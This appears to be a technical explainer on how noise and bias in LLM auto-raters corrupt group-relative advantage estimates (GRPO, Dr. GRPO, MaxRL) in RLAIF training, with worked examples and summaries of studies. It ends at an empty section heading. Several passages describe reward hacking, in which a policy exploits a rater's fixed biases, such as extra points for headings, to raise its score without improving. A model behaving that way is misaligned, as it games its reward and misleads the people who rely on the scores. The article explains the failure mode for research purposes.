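# How noise in LLM auto-raters corrupts group-relative advantage estimates in RLAIF training

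## How an auto-rater's scores become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using rewards from another AI system instead of a person. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt. A second language model, the auto-rater (or LLM judge), gives each response a score, often a whole number from 1 to 10. The training algorithm then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. An auto-rater's scores are partly random, so comparisons between them are too. How much harm this randomness does depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

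### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every response. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can produce the score by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. Researchers call training on these scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody can write such a checker for prompts like "explain inflation to a ten-year-old" or "draft a tactful reply to this complaint", which have many good responses and no answer key. Human scoring would be too slow, because the policy generates hundreds of new responses at every step and training can't continue until they are all scored.

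Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, name long-form question answering and open-ended instruction following as typical uses of auto-raters. They value auto-raters for their speed and for their ability to apply a written rubric, which lets a partly good response earn partial credit. Their own rubric has five requirements, including safety and factual accuracy, and five softer criteria, such as helpfulness and conciseness. The auto-rater weighs the softer criteria together and returns one integer from 1 to 10, but a response that breaks any requirement is supposed to get the lowest score, however good it is otherwise. One judgement about one requirement can therefore move a score from near the top of the scale to the bottom.

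### One training step

In the main experiments of Patel and colleagues, for example, one of the policies is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. The auto-rater, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, has about 30 billion.

Each training step begins with a batch of 64 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad public dataset. The policy samples a group of eight responses to each prompt (the group size is written G), which gives 512 responses in total. Each response can run to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The auto-rater scores each response once. Its reply is limited to 64 tokens and must open with the rating in a fixed format, so it writes no reasoning before the rating.

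The algorithm uses the eight scores in a group to compute an advantage for each response. An advantage is a signed number that sets how strongly training makes a response more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative).

To update the policy, the algorithm first works out, for each token in a response, which small change to the policy's parameters would make that token more probable at that position. It multiplies this change by the response's advantage and combines the results over the whole batch. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so one integer from the auto-rater sets the direction of as many as 1,024 adjustments, including those for sentences that had nothing to do with why the score was high or low. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the algorithm limits how much any token's change in probability can count in one update and applies a small penalty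 for drifting away from the starting model.

The next step repeats this process on new prompts, using responses from the updated policy. One pass through the dataset took Patel and colleagues seven to nine hours on eight H100 GPUs.

### Why the algorithm subtracts a baseline

It may seem odd to go through advantages at all. Why not multiply by the score?

Weighting updates by raw scores works in principle but is very inefficient in practice. Suppose a logistic policy can give only two responses to a prompt, one worth 8 and one worth 5, and currently gives each half the time. A single parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes the better response more likely. The change that makes the better response more likely is +0.5, and the change that makes the worse one more likely is −0.5. With each change multiplied by the raw score, a step that samples the better response moves the parameter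 by 8 × 0.5 = +4. A step that samples the worse one moves it by 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5, which is the wrong direction. The average is +0.75, so training does eventually favour the better response, but the individual steps are much larger than the average and go in both directions.

If the average score, 6.5, is subtracted before multiplying, the better response contributes 1.5 × 0.5 = +0.75 and the worse one contributes (−1.5) × (−0.5) = +0.75. The average contribution is unchanged, but it no longer swings depending on which response is sampled.

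The number subtracted is called the baseline, and the result holds well beyond the toy case. Write π(o) for the probability that the policy gives response o, B for the baseline, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. On average, subtracting B changes the update by B times the sum of π(o) × ∇log π(o) over all possible responses. Since π(o) × ∇log π(o) equals ∇π(o), the sum is the slope of the total probability. That slope is zero because the total probability is always 1, so the average update stays the same. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out this derivation for language models. The derivation requires that B not depend on the response whose score it is subtracted from.

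The best-known older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict scores, which takes a lot of compute to train. Group methods use the group's average score instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as a measure of a response's value relative to other responses to the same prompt. This suits auto-raters because a 7 may be a high score for one prompt and a low score for another.

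The group's average includes the response's own score, so it depends on the response. Liu and colleagues show that this does no harm, because the centred score is exactly (G − 1)/G times what it would be if the average covered only the other responses. With eight responses, this factor is seven-eighths, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it.

### Three formulas

Here, r is a response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Three advantage estimators recur in work on this subject. They all start from r − μ but differ in what they divide it by.

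**GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization) divides by the standard deviation:

A = (r − μ) / σ

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 to train its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. GRPO's divisor puts every prompt on a common scale, so that prompts with widely spread scores do not outweigh those with similar scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) credits the divisor with lowering the variance of the updates and making training more stable.

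**Dr. GRPO** (short for "GRPO Done Right") has no divisor:

A = r − μ

Liu and colleagues proposed dropping σ because dividing by it, while putting scores on a common scale, also gives extra weight to prompts whose scores barely differ. With pass/fail rewards, these are the prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so they call the effect a difficulty bias. They also drop a second divisor, the length of the response, which had penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. Their experiments compare GRPO with a version that lacks both divisors, and the clearest result is that wrong answers became much shorter. This is good evidence about the effect of the length divisor but rather weak evidence about the effect of σ alone.

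**MaxRL** (Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning) divides by the mean:

A = (r − μ) / μ

Dividing by the group's mean reward is meant to make hard prompts count for more. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, the probability that the policy answers correctly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) maximises the logarithm of p instead. The slope of log p is the slope of p multiplied by 1/p, so a prompt that the policy solves one time in ten gets ten times the weight it would get in ordinary reinforcement learning. When a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the group's mean reward estimates p, so dividing by it supplies the 1/p factor.

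Pass/fail groups show the differences clearly. If one response out of eight passes, its advantage is +0.88 under Dr. GRPO, +2.65 under GRPO and +7 under MaxRL. If seven pass, each of them gets +0.13 under Dr. GRPO, +0.38 under GRPO and +0.14 under MaxRL. The one failure in that second group gets −2.65 under GRPO, the same magnitude as the one success in the first group, but only −1 under MaxRL.

The case for MaxRL is weaker when scores run from 1 to 10, because their mean is not a probability. Tajwar and colleagues themselves say that the method does not extend directly to rewards of arbitrary value. One fix, from *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026), is to rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and treat each as the probability of accepting the response, which makes their mean a probability again. Patel and colleagues, who use MaxRL as a baseline, state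 its formula with the mean of the scores themselves.

### Eight scores, worked through

Take a group of eight responses whose true scores are 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, and suppose for now that the auto-rater gets every one of them right. The scores add up to 52, so the mean is 6.5. The distances from the mean are 1.5 for the 5s and 8s and 0.5 for the 6s and 7s. Their squares average 1.25, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 1.118. (Some software divides the summed squares by seven instead of eight. It would get 1.195, and slightly smaller advantages.)

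| Score | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MaxRL, scores as given | MaxRL, scores rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.34 | −1.50 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| 6 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 7 | +0.45 | +0.50 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| 8 | +1.34 | +1.50 | +0.23 | +0.27 |

Within the group, the columns carry the same information because each is a fixed multiple of the others. The responses keep the same order in every column, and each column sums to zero over the eight responses. The responses that scored 6 may be decent answers, but the update still makes them less likely because they scored below the group's average. If all eight responses had scored 6, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would provide no training signal.

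The divisor matters when this group shares a batch with others. A harder prompt might get scores of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The spread is the same as in the example group, so GRPO and Dr. GRPO still give the best responses +1.34 and +1.50, respectively. MaxRL gives them +0.43 instead of +0.23 because the mean is lower, at 3.5. On another prompt, four responses might score 6 and four might score 7. The standard deviation is then only 0.5, and GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. A one-point difference in score becomes a difference of 2 units of advantage, compared with 0.89 in the example group. Under Dr. GRPO, it is 1 unit in both groups.

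MaxRL is also unusual in that its advantages depend on where the scale begins, which is why the last two columns of the table differ. The difference is minor for the example group, but for a group with a mean score of 2, the rescaled version gives advantages twice as large for the same responses.

### When the score is wrong

None of the three formulas has a term for error in r, so the auto-rater's score enters the mean, the divisor and the response's own advantage as if it were exact. Patel and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because their auto-rater often gave a different score when it rated the same response again, and they designed a different estimator to address it. El Mansouri and colleagues also warn that running GRPO or Dr. GRPO on noisy rewards without accounting for the noise can make the policy worse.

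Suppose the auto-rater gives a 7 to one of the two responses in the example group that should score 6. This one-point error is the smallest the scale allows. The mean rises to 6.625 and the standard deviation falls slightly, to 1.11. Under GRPO, the response's advantage changes from −0.45 to +0.34, so the update reinforces an answer it should have discouraged. The other seven advantages also shift, although the auto-rater scored those responses correctly.

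## What noise in a score is, and how much has been measured

The auto-rater in the last example gave a 7 to a response that deserved a 6. If it scored the response again, it might return a 6 or a 5, in which case the 7 was a random error. Or it might return a 7 every time, perhaps because it gives higher scores to responses with tidy headings. The two errors have the same effect on a single training step but very different effects over thousands of steps.

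### Three parts of a score

It helps to write a score r as a sum:

r = q + b + e

Here q is the response's true quality, the score it would get if the rubric were applied perfectly. The fixed error, b, is the part of the scoring error that repeats whenever the same auto-rater scores the same input. The sampling noise, e, is the part that changes between calls. Its mean is zero by definition, because b includes any error that remains after averaging.

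Suppose an auto-rater scores a response four times, and the response's true quality is 6. If the scores are 5, 7, 6 and 6, they average 6, so the only apparent error is sampling noise. If all four scores are 7, the rater appears to have a fixed error of +1 and no sampling noise. If the scores are 8, 6, 7 and 7, it appears to have both.

Sampling noise comes from the random choice of each token in a language model's output. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 50% for "7", 30% for "6" and 20% for "8", and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token.

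Sampling noise mostly just slows training. It doesn't depend on what a response contains, so scores that are too high and too low for similar responses tend to cancel over many steps. A fixed error doesn't cancel, because it shifts scores in the same direction every time. If headings earn an extra point regardless of the quality of the text beneath them, responses with headings get higher advantages in group after group, and the policy learns to write headings. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the task, and it gets worse with more training.

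Fixed errors do this damage when they differ between the responses in a group and depend on something the policy can repeat. Under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, an auto-rater that takes a point off every response is harmless, because subtracting the group mean cancels the deduction. An error that depends on incidental wording the policy never repeats also does little harm in the long run, although scoring that response a hundred times would not expose it.

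Patel and colleagues list both prompt sensitivity and sampling randomness as reasons auto-raters are unpredictable. In a training run, though, the auto-rater usually receives the same instructions at every call, so any error caused by their wording is fixed. It would become sampling noise only if the trainers drew a new wording at random for each call. The effect of a response's own phrasing is also fixed, since it repeats each time that response is rescored.

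The model also separates consistency from validity, which people often confuse. An auto-rater is consistent if e is small, and valid if its scores track q. An auto-rater that gave every response a 6 would be perfectly consistent but useless, because its scores would not vary with q.

### Sixteen scores for every response

Patel and colleagues measured the sampling noise of the auto-rater they train with. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback and sampled eight responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then ran the auto-rater 16 times on every response at temperature 1, whereas it is run only once in ordinary training. This produced 128,000 scores.

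They summarised each grid with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, a 1939 statistic that measures how well several raters agree on a ranking. Each pass counts as a separate rater and ranks the eight responses from 1 to 8, and each response's total is the sum of its 16 ranks. If all the passes agree, the totals are 16, 32, 48 and so on up to 128. If the rankings are unrelated, every total lies near 72. W is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from 72, divided by the largest sum possible, which here is 10,752. Complete agreement gives 1, and 16 random rankings give about 0.06 on average.

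The median W was 0.614, with a long tail of groups well below that. If there are no ties, the average rank correlation between two passes is (16W − 1)/15, which is 0.59 for the median group. This correlation is perhaps more relevant to training than W, because a second scoring of the same eight responses would have produced a ranking only moderately similar to the first.

Patel and colleagues conjecture that W should be at least 0.9 for stable training, because the 16 "raters" are all the same model. Whatever the right threshold is, the measured value of 0.614 means that the raters' rankings differ a lot.

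A low W does not necessarily mean large errors. If eight responses are almost equally good, errors of one point are enough to reorder them and make W low. Ties, which are common when eight responses share ten possible scores, also lower W unless the formula corrects for them.

The spread of the 16 scores for a single response shows the errors more directly. In the worst cases the standard deviation reached about 4.5, the maximum possible on a scale from 1 to 10, which requires eight 1s and eight 10s. Patel and colleagues report that the same response received a 2 on one call and a 10 on another. The strict requirements in their rubric may be partly responsible, since an auto-rater that is unsure whether a borderline response breaks one of them would score it near the bottom of the scale on some calls and near the top on others.

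They also computed the excess kurtosis of each set of 16 scores, which is high when most of the spread comes from a few extreme values. It reached about 10. Fifteen identical scores and one stray would give 11.1, so at this extreme the auto-rater returns nearly the same score in 15 of 16 calls and a different one in the other. Both figures are maximums, and most responses will have had less noisy scores.

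The average scores varied much more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the auto-rater reacts more to the prompt than to the details of a response. But eight responses from one model to the same prompt may also just be similar. Either way, subtracting the group mean removes the large differences between prompts and leaves only the small differences between responses for training.

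### Rewriting a response without changing its content

Repeated calls cannot reveal an error that is the same every time. To find one, researchers have to change something that should not affect the score and see whether the score changes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* with travel plans for groups whose members have conflicting wishes.

The test used five real travel requests, each with two, three, five or eight travellers, and a good, a middling and a poor plan for each combination, 60 plans in all. Each plan was rewritten 55 times. Some rewrites discussed the travellers in a different order, and others changed the formatting, moved evidence around or paraphrased the text. To keep the content the same, a language model first extracted the places, times, prices and constraints into a structured record that every rewrite had to follow. Three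 auto-raters scored all the rewrites at temperature 0. They also scored each original plan five times, unchanged.

The table gives the variance of the scores for the good and middling plans, as a range over the different numbers of travellers.

| Auto-rater | Variance over exact repeats | Variance over rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 | 0.25 to 1.72 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.15 to 0.67 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
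| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.47 to 1.77 | 0.68 to 1.72 |

Gemini-3-Flash returned the same score on every repeat, so a test like the one in the previous section would have found no error. But when a travel plan was reworded, its scores varied, with a variance of up to 1.72. All of that variance is fixed error, because the repeats did not vary. The true scores of the example group (5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8) have a variance of 1.25, so wording alone could spread the scores of one plan more widely than quality spreads the scores of those eight responses.

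The results for the other two auto-raters are harder to interpret because their rewrite variance includes some repeat variance. Pooled across all three auto-raters, the rewrite variance for the good and middling plans for eight travellers was 1.10, and the repeat variance was 0.42.

One case was a plan for a weekend trip for a photographer, a person with limited mobility and a person on a tight schedule. Changing only the order in which the plan discussed them moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3 across five orders.

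Zheng and colleagues assume that a human rater would give all the rewrites of a plan the same score. This is reasonable when a rewrite changes the order, but a person might find one paraphrase clearer than another, so a little of the variance may reflect real differences. Scores for the poor plans varied less, probably because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether scores would vary less with a more structured method. Besides asking Gemini for one overall score, they tried a rubric with fixed dimensions and weights, a checklist of yes/no items, and a decomposed method in which the auto-rater scores how well the plan serves each traveller and also sets a weight for each traveller.

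| Scoring method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Rubric | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Decomposed, auto-rater sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Decomposed, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Decomposed, weights fixed in advance | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

These are rewrite variances for the good and middling plans. The rubric halved the variance for the larger parties but raised it for two travellers. The checklist had the highest variance in almost every case. Each yes/no answer that flips moves its total by a whole step.

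The last row shows DECOMPR, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It sets the weights from the travel request alone, before any plan is scored, so they cannot drift from one plan to the next. It gives more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet. DECOMPR reduces the variance modestly for eight travellers, from 0.96 to 0.75, and makes no difference for five. Zheng and colleagues estimate that drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in the decomposed scores, so fixing the weights could not reduce the variance much.

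Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 6,000 requests, once with each kind of reward, and tested it on 650 new tasks. On the benchmark's measure of how well the plans served the group, the policy scored 6.17 before this training. It scored 7.07 after training with DECOMPR, 6.50 with the overall score, 6.31 with the rubric and 6.28 with the checklist. Only DECOMPR made the plans fairer than before training.

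Steadier scores do not account for all of this. For large parties, the rubric was about twice as steady as the single overall score, yet training on it produced a slightly worse policy. DECOMPR as used in training also replaces much of the auto-rater's judgement with tool lookups and programmed checks, so it probably measures plan quality better as well as more consistently.

The policy can exploit scoring errors caused by surface changes only if those errors push scores in a particular direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, found a strongly directional effect in a different task. Four auto-raters read 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype and judged whether each response was biased, meaning it took a side, or neutral. The researchers then added typos or informal spelling to the responses, or removed punctuation. At a realistic amount of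 such noise, between 0.7% and 12.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the auto-rater and the type of noise. Changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1.

Repeated scoring would not cancel an error like that. The newest open model in the test, Gemma-4-12B, changed at most 1.8% of its verdicts, while the 12.3% came from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. Better auto-raters therefore seem to reduce the problem.

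### What temperature 0 removes

Setting the temperature to 0 does not seem to eliminate sampling noise. In the travel study, DeepSeek's scores for identical plans still varied a good deal at that setting.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of good responses on 29 tasks, judging each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of trials that disagree with the most common verdict. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced it from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini still split its verdicts evenly at temperature 0.

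Yagubyan attributes the remainder to the servers. They process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Some of the flips may instead come from the order of the two responses, which varied at random between trials, because GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer whichever came first.

Even where temperature 0 makes the scores repeatable, it may turn part of the random error into a fixed error rather than remove it. Suppose an auto-rater gives a response a 7 with probability 40%, a 4 with probability 30% and a 3 with probability 30%. At temperature 1, its scores average 4.9. At temperature 0, it returns a 7 every time. If the true quality is 5, temperature 0 has replaced large sampling noise around a nearly correct average with a fixed error of +2.

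*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) compared model scores of students' mathematical explanations with human scores. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the small model GPT-5.4 Nano, kappa was 0.56 at temperature 0 and 0.75 at temperature 1. Kappa rose less for GPT-5.4 Mini and barely changed for two other models.

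Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found that three auto-raters agreed slightly less with human labels with sampling switched off (temperature 0). The drops were under one percentage point, which for at least one of the models is within the variation they saw between ordinary runs. Temperature 0 makes scores more repeatable, but these results give no reason to assume that it makes them more accurate.

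### Changing the auto-rater's instructions

If a fixed prompt produces a fixed error, a different prompt with the same meaning should produce a different error. Yagubyan tested this on ten of the tasks, using a second template that asked for the same judgement in different words. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten tasks for each of the two models). The test was small, the responses were closely matched, and each majority rests on only 20 trials, so chance may have produced some of the changes. Still, the result suggests that the choice of template can determine which of two good responses a policy learns to imitate.

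*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a larger test, in which a panel of models scored school essays with two versions of the same rubric, to see whether the models kept the same order of strictness. They mostly did in Portuguese, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89, but less so in English, where it was 0.56. A change in overall strictness would cancel within a training group, so this matters less for training than Yagubyan's result, but it shows the same dependence on wording.

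In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt of a small Qwen model and found, more reassuringly, that the rate at which it contradicted itself hardly changed. This doesn't show that its preferences stayed the same, because an auto-rater can contradict itself equally often under two prompts and still prefer different responses.

### Consistent about the wrong score

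Sunkavalli's main experiment comes closest to measuring all three parts of a score at once. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times at temperature 0.7, on the 0 to 1,000 scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam.

Because every model scored every essay repeatedly, Sunkavalli could split the variance of the scores by source. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7%, and differences between topics for another 3.5%. Some models were simply stricter than others, which accounted for 16.7%. A further 14.3% came from particular models over- or underrating particular essays in comparison with the rest of the panel, and repeat scoring accounted for 7.8%. (The last 1% reflects models being stricter on some topics than on others.)

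In a training run, one auto-rater scores the whole group, so its strictness drops out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The 14.3% remains because it is a fixed error that differs from response to response, and it is nearly twice as large as the sampling noise. That figure is also an underestimate, because this calculation would count a mistake that all 12 models share, such as a bias toward long words, as a difference between essays.

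The scores were stable by the usual standards. For nine of the 12 models, a single score was enough to reach 0.80 on a reliability scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable. But their correlation with human scores was only 0.47 to 0.56. Errors in the human scores, which came from online correction services, lower the correlation. However, Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked independently. On three of the four, even the best model's typical error was larger than the typical gap between the two people's marks.

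Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the sampling noise, removing between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model. It changed the models' average scores by no more than 9 points in 1,000, so the strict models still gave lower scores than the others.

### Why some auto-raters look almost perfectly consistent

Some auto-raters show very little sampling noise. In Frohn's study for Khan Academy, four models assessed 900 conversations in which students explained their reasoning. Each call asked whether the student had met one specific criterion, yes or no. Frohn repeated the calls up to seven times at temperature 1 and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two ratings, which ranged from 0.886 to 0.969. Here too the models were more consistent than accurate, since agreement between a single call and human raters at the same temperature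 was lower, at 0.70 to 0.76.

This result and the median W of 0.614 are not on a common scale, but consistency does differ between the two tasks, partly because of what the model is asked. Whether a student mentioned that a line's slope is negative has a fairly clear answer, and a model that puts 98% of its probability on "yes" will almost always give the same answer again. When a model scores general helpfulness from 1 to 10, several neighbouring numbers are about equally defensible.

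Raters can be inconsistent even on yes/no questions. Haldar and Hockenmaier asked three models, three times each, a broad yes/no question about whole summaries: whether they were factually consistent with their source articles. Self-agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was 0.33 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When the same models chose the better of two chatbot conversations, the figures fell to between 0.27 and 0.56, and Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, Qwen and DeepSeek were fairly consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency.

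The similarity of the responses probably matters even more for training. Feng and colleagues collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from one model, as they do in a training group. Thirteen auto-raters compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted how often the two verdicts disagreed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the auto-rater that Patel and colleagues use, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 16.2% in the easy version to 41.3% in the hard one. Across all the auto-raters, it roughly tripled.

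This measure mixes sampling noise with a preference for the first or second position, which does not arise when an auto-rater scores responses one at a time. The increase is still informative because the two versions used the same auto-raters and procedure and differed only in the answers. Inconsistency also rose among human raters when different people judged the two orders, from 14.5% of pairs in the easy version to 33.2% in the hard one.

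An auto-rater's inconsistency seems to come partly from criteria that shift from one comparison to the next. When Feng and colleagues had a model write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair, the share of inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1%. This is a useful gain, and the method resembles fixing the weights in advance, but most of the inconsistency remains.

Test conditions can also hide noise. In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for a single response had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, far from the extremes Patel and colleagues saw. But those responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and scores that close to the top of the scale have little room to vary. Measuring how noisy an auto-rater will be in training requires testing it on groups of responses from the policy, with the training run's rubric and temperature.

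## What happens to noise when the group mean is subtracted

All three advantage formulas begin by subtracting the group's mean score, and Dr. GRPO's formula has no other step. The subtraction removes any error that the whole group shares. If an error affects only one response's score, most of it remains in that response's advantage, and the advantages of the other seven shift slightly in the opposite direction.

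### The noisy gap

Write u for a response's total error, so that u = b + e and the score is r = q + u. With a bar marking the group's mean, the centred score is

r − r̄ = (q − q̄) + (u − ū)

The observed gap, which Zheng and colleagues call the noisy gap, is the true gap plus the response's own error minus the group's mean error.

An error common to all eight responses to a prompt appears in both u and ū and cancels, so an auto-rater that is equally strict with all of them does no harm. But the cancellation fails at the ends of the scale. For example, an auto-rater that is three points too generous gives a 10 both to responses that deserve a 7 and to those that deserve an 8, so the difference between them is lost.

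Subtracting the group mean does not remove an error in a single score. In the earlier case of a 6 scored as a 7, that response's gap moves from −0.5 to +0.375, and each of the other seven gaps falls by 0.125.

Now suppose that all eight errors are independent and have the same variance, σᵤ² (the subscript distinguishes it from σ, the spread of the scores). Each response carries seven-eighths of its own error and one-eighth of each of the others. The variance of the error in its gap is therefore (7/8)² σᵤ² + 7 × (1/8)² σᵤ², which comes to 7/8 of σᵤ². For any group size it is

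σᵤ² × (1 − 1/G)

In a group of eight, subtracting the mean removes only an eighth of the variance of independent errors. In a group of two it removes half, but this doesn't help, because each response's quality then differs from the group mean by only half the difference in quality between the two responses.

Real errors are often partly shared and partly independent. If every pair of errors in the group has correlation ρ, the variance left after subtracting the mean is σᵤ² × (1 − ρ) × (1 − 1/G). A positive ρ therefore reduces the noise, because the shared part of the errors cancels. Zheng and colleagues, however, list correlation between errors on the same prompt among the reasons why real training is noisier than their theory predicts. Correlation does harm when only some of the responses share an error. For example, if four of the eight responses have headings and each earns an extra point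 for them, their gaps from the mean rise by half a point and those of the other four fall by half a point.

### Why zero-mean noise leaves the average update unchanged

Let S stand for ∇log π(o), the change in the policy's parameters that makes a response more probable. Leaving aside the limits on step size, the Dr. GRPO update for a prompt is the average of gap × S over the group. Since the gap is a sum, the update splits into the part that perfect scores would have produced and a part due to error:

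(1/G) × Σ (uᵢ − ū) Sᵢ

If the auto-rater scored the same eight responses repeatedly, the Sᵢ would stay the same, because they depend only on the policy and the text. If each uᵢ averages zero over the repeats, the whole sum does too. The noisy update, averaged over the auto-rater's randomness, then equals the update that perfect scores would give for the same responses.

On average, that update equals the true gradient of expected quality times (G − 1)/G, a factor that appears because the group mean includes the response's own score. The other scores act as a baseline. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that they drop out on average because they belong to independently drawn responses.

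*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves the same factor and sets out the conditions for it. With noisy scores, four conditions matter most.

- The error must average zero for each response separately. An average of zero over all responses is not enough. Even pure randomness can break this condition near the ends of the scale, since a response that deserves a 10 can only score too low.
- The responses must be independent draws from the current policy. This is only approximately true when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch.
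- The auto-rater must not change as the policy changes. A separate, frozen model meets this condition, but a policy that scores its own responses does not.
- The update must be proportional to the gap. Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks this condition, and *Luck Is Not Skill* explicitly excludes it from the proof. The limit on how far a token's probability can move also breaks it, though probably less severely.

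Fixed errors fail the first condition by definition. Only the e part of u averages out, so the expected update is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the sum of average quality and average fixed error, and the fixed-error term drives reward hacking.

Sampling noise adds variance to each update. The amount depends roughly on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance of true quality within the group divided by σᵤ². True gaps and errors multiply the same S, so if quality is only weakly related to any one parameter, each adds variance to the update in proportion to its own variance. Noise then multiplies the update's variance by about 1 + 1/SNR, and the policy needs about that many times as many responses for an equally precise update. The factor is 1.25 at an SNR of 4, 2 at an SNR of 1, and 5 at an SNR of 0.25. It is smaller if different prompts pull the policy in different directions,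 because that adds variance even when the scores are perfect.

### How often the sign is wrong

An update can be right on average and still reinforce the wrong responses in a particular group. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often this happens, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

Take a response whose true gap is d, with d above zero. Its observed gap is normally distributed around d with variance σᵤ² × (1 − 1/G). The sign is correct if the observed gap is also above zero, which happens with probability

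Φ( d / (σᵤ × √(1 − 1/G)) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Negative gaps work the same way, with the size of d in place of d. For a response exactly one standard deviation of true quality from the group's mean, d/σᵤ is the square root of the SNR, so the formula becomes

P(correct sign) = Φ( √SNR / √(1 − 1/G) )

The second column of the table gives this probability for groups of eight. The other columns give the results of the general formula for the example group, where the 6s and 7s are 0.45 standard deviations from the mean and the 5s and 8s are 1.34.

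| SNR | One standard deviation from the mean | True score 6 or 7 | True score 5 or 8 | Wrong signs expected in the group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 59% | 76% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 63% | 84% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 86% | 68% | 92% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 93% | 75% | 98% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | over 99% | 0.7 |

In the example group, an SNR of 1 means a typical error of 1.1 points. Rewording alone shifted the scores of the travel plans for eight travellers by about as much. Their pooled variance of 1.10 would give the example group an SNR of 1.14.

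Zheng and colleagues call the 86% figure optimistic because most responses usually lie within one standard deviation of the mean. At an SNR of 1, a 6 or a 7 gets the wrong sign almost a third of the time. Even at an SNR of 4, this happens about one time in six.

Wrong signs near the mean are common, but each does little harm. If a response with a true score of 7 has a true gap of +0.5 and an error of −0.6, its observed gap is −0.1, and the update discourages it only slightly. If a response with a true score of 8 has an error of −1.4, its gap drops from +1.5 to +0.1, so it keeps the correct sign but loses nearly all the reinforcement it should have had. Under Dr. GRPO, the damage to an update grows with the size of the error, whether or not the sign flips. The share of correct signs is therefore a convenient summary of how reliable a group's advantages are, but a poor measure of how much harm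 the errors do.

### Slower learning or wrong learning

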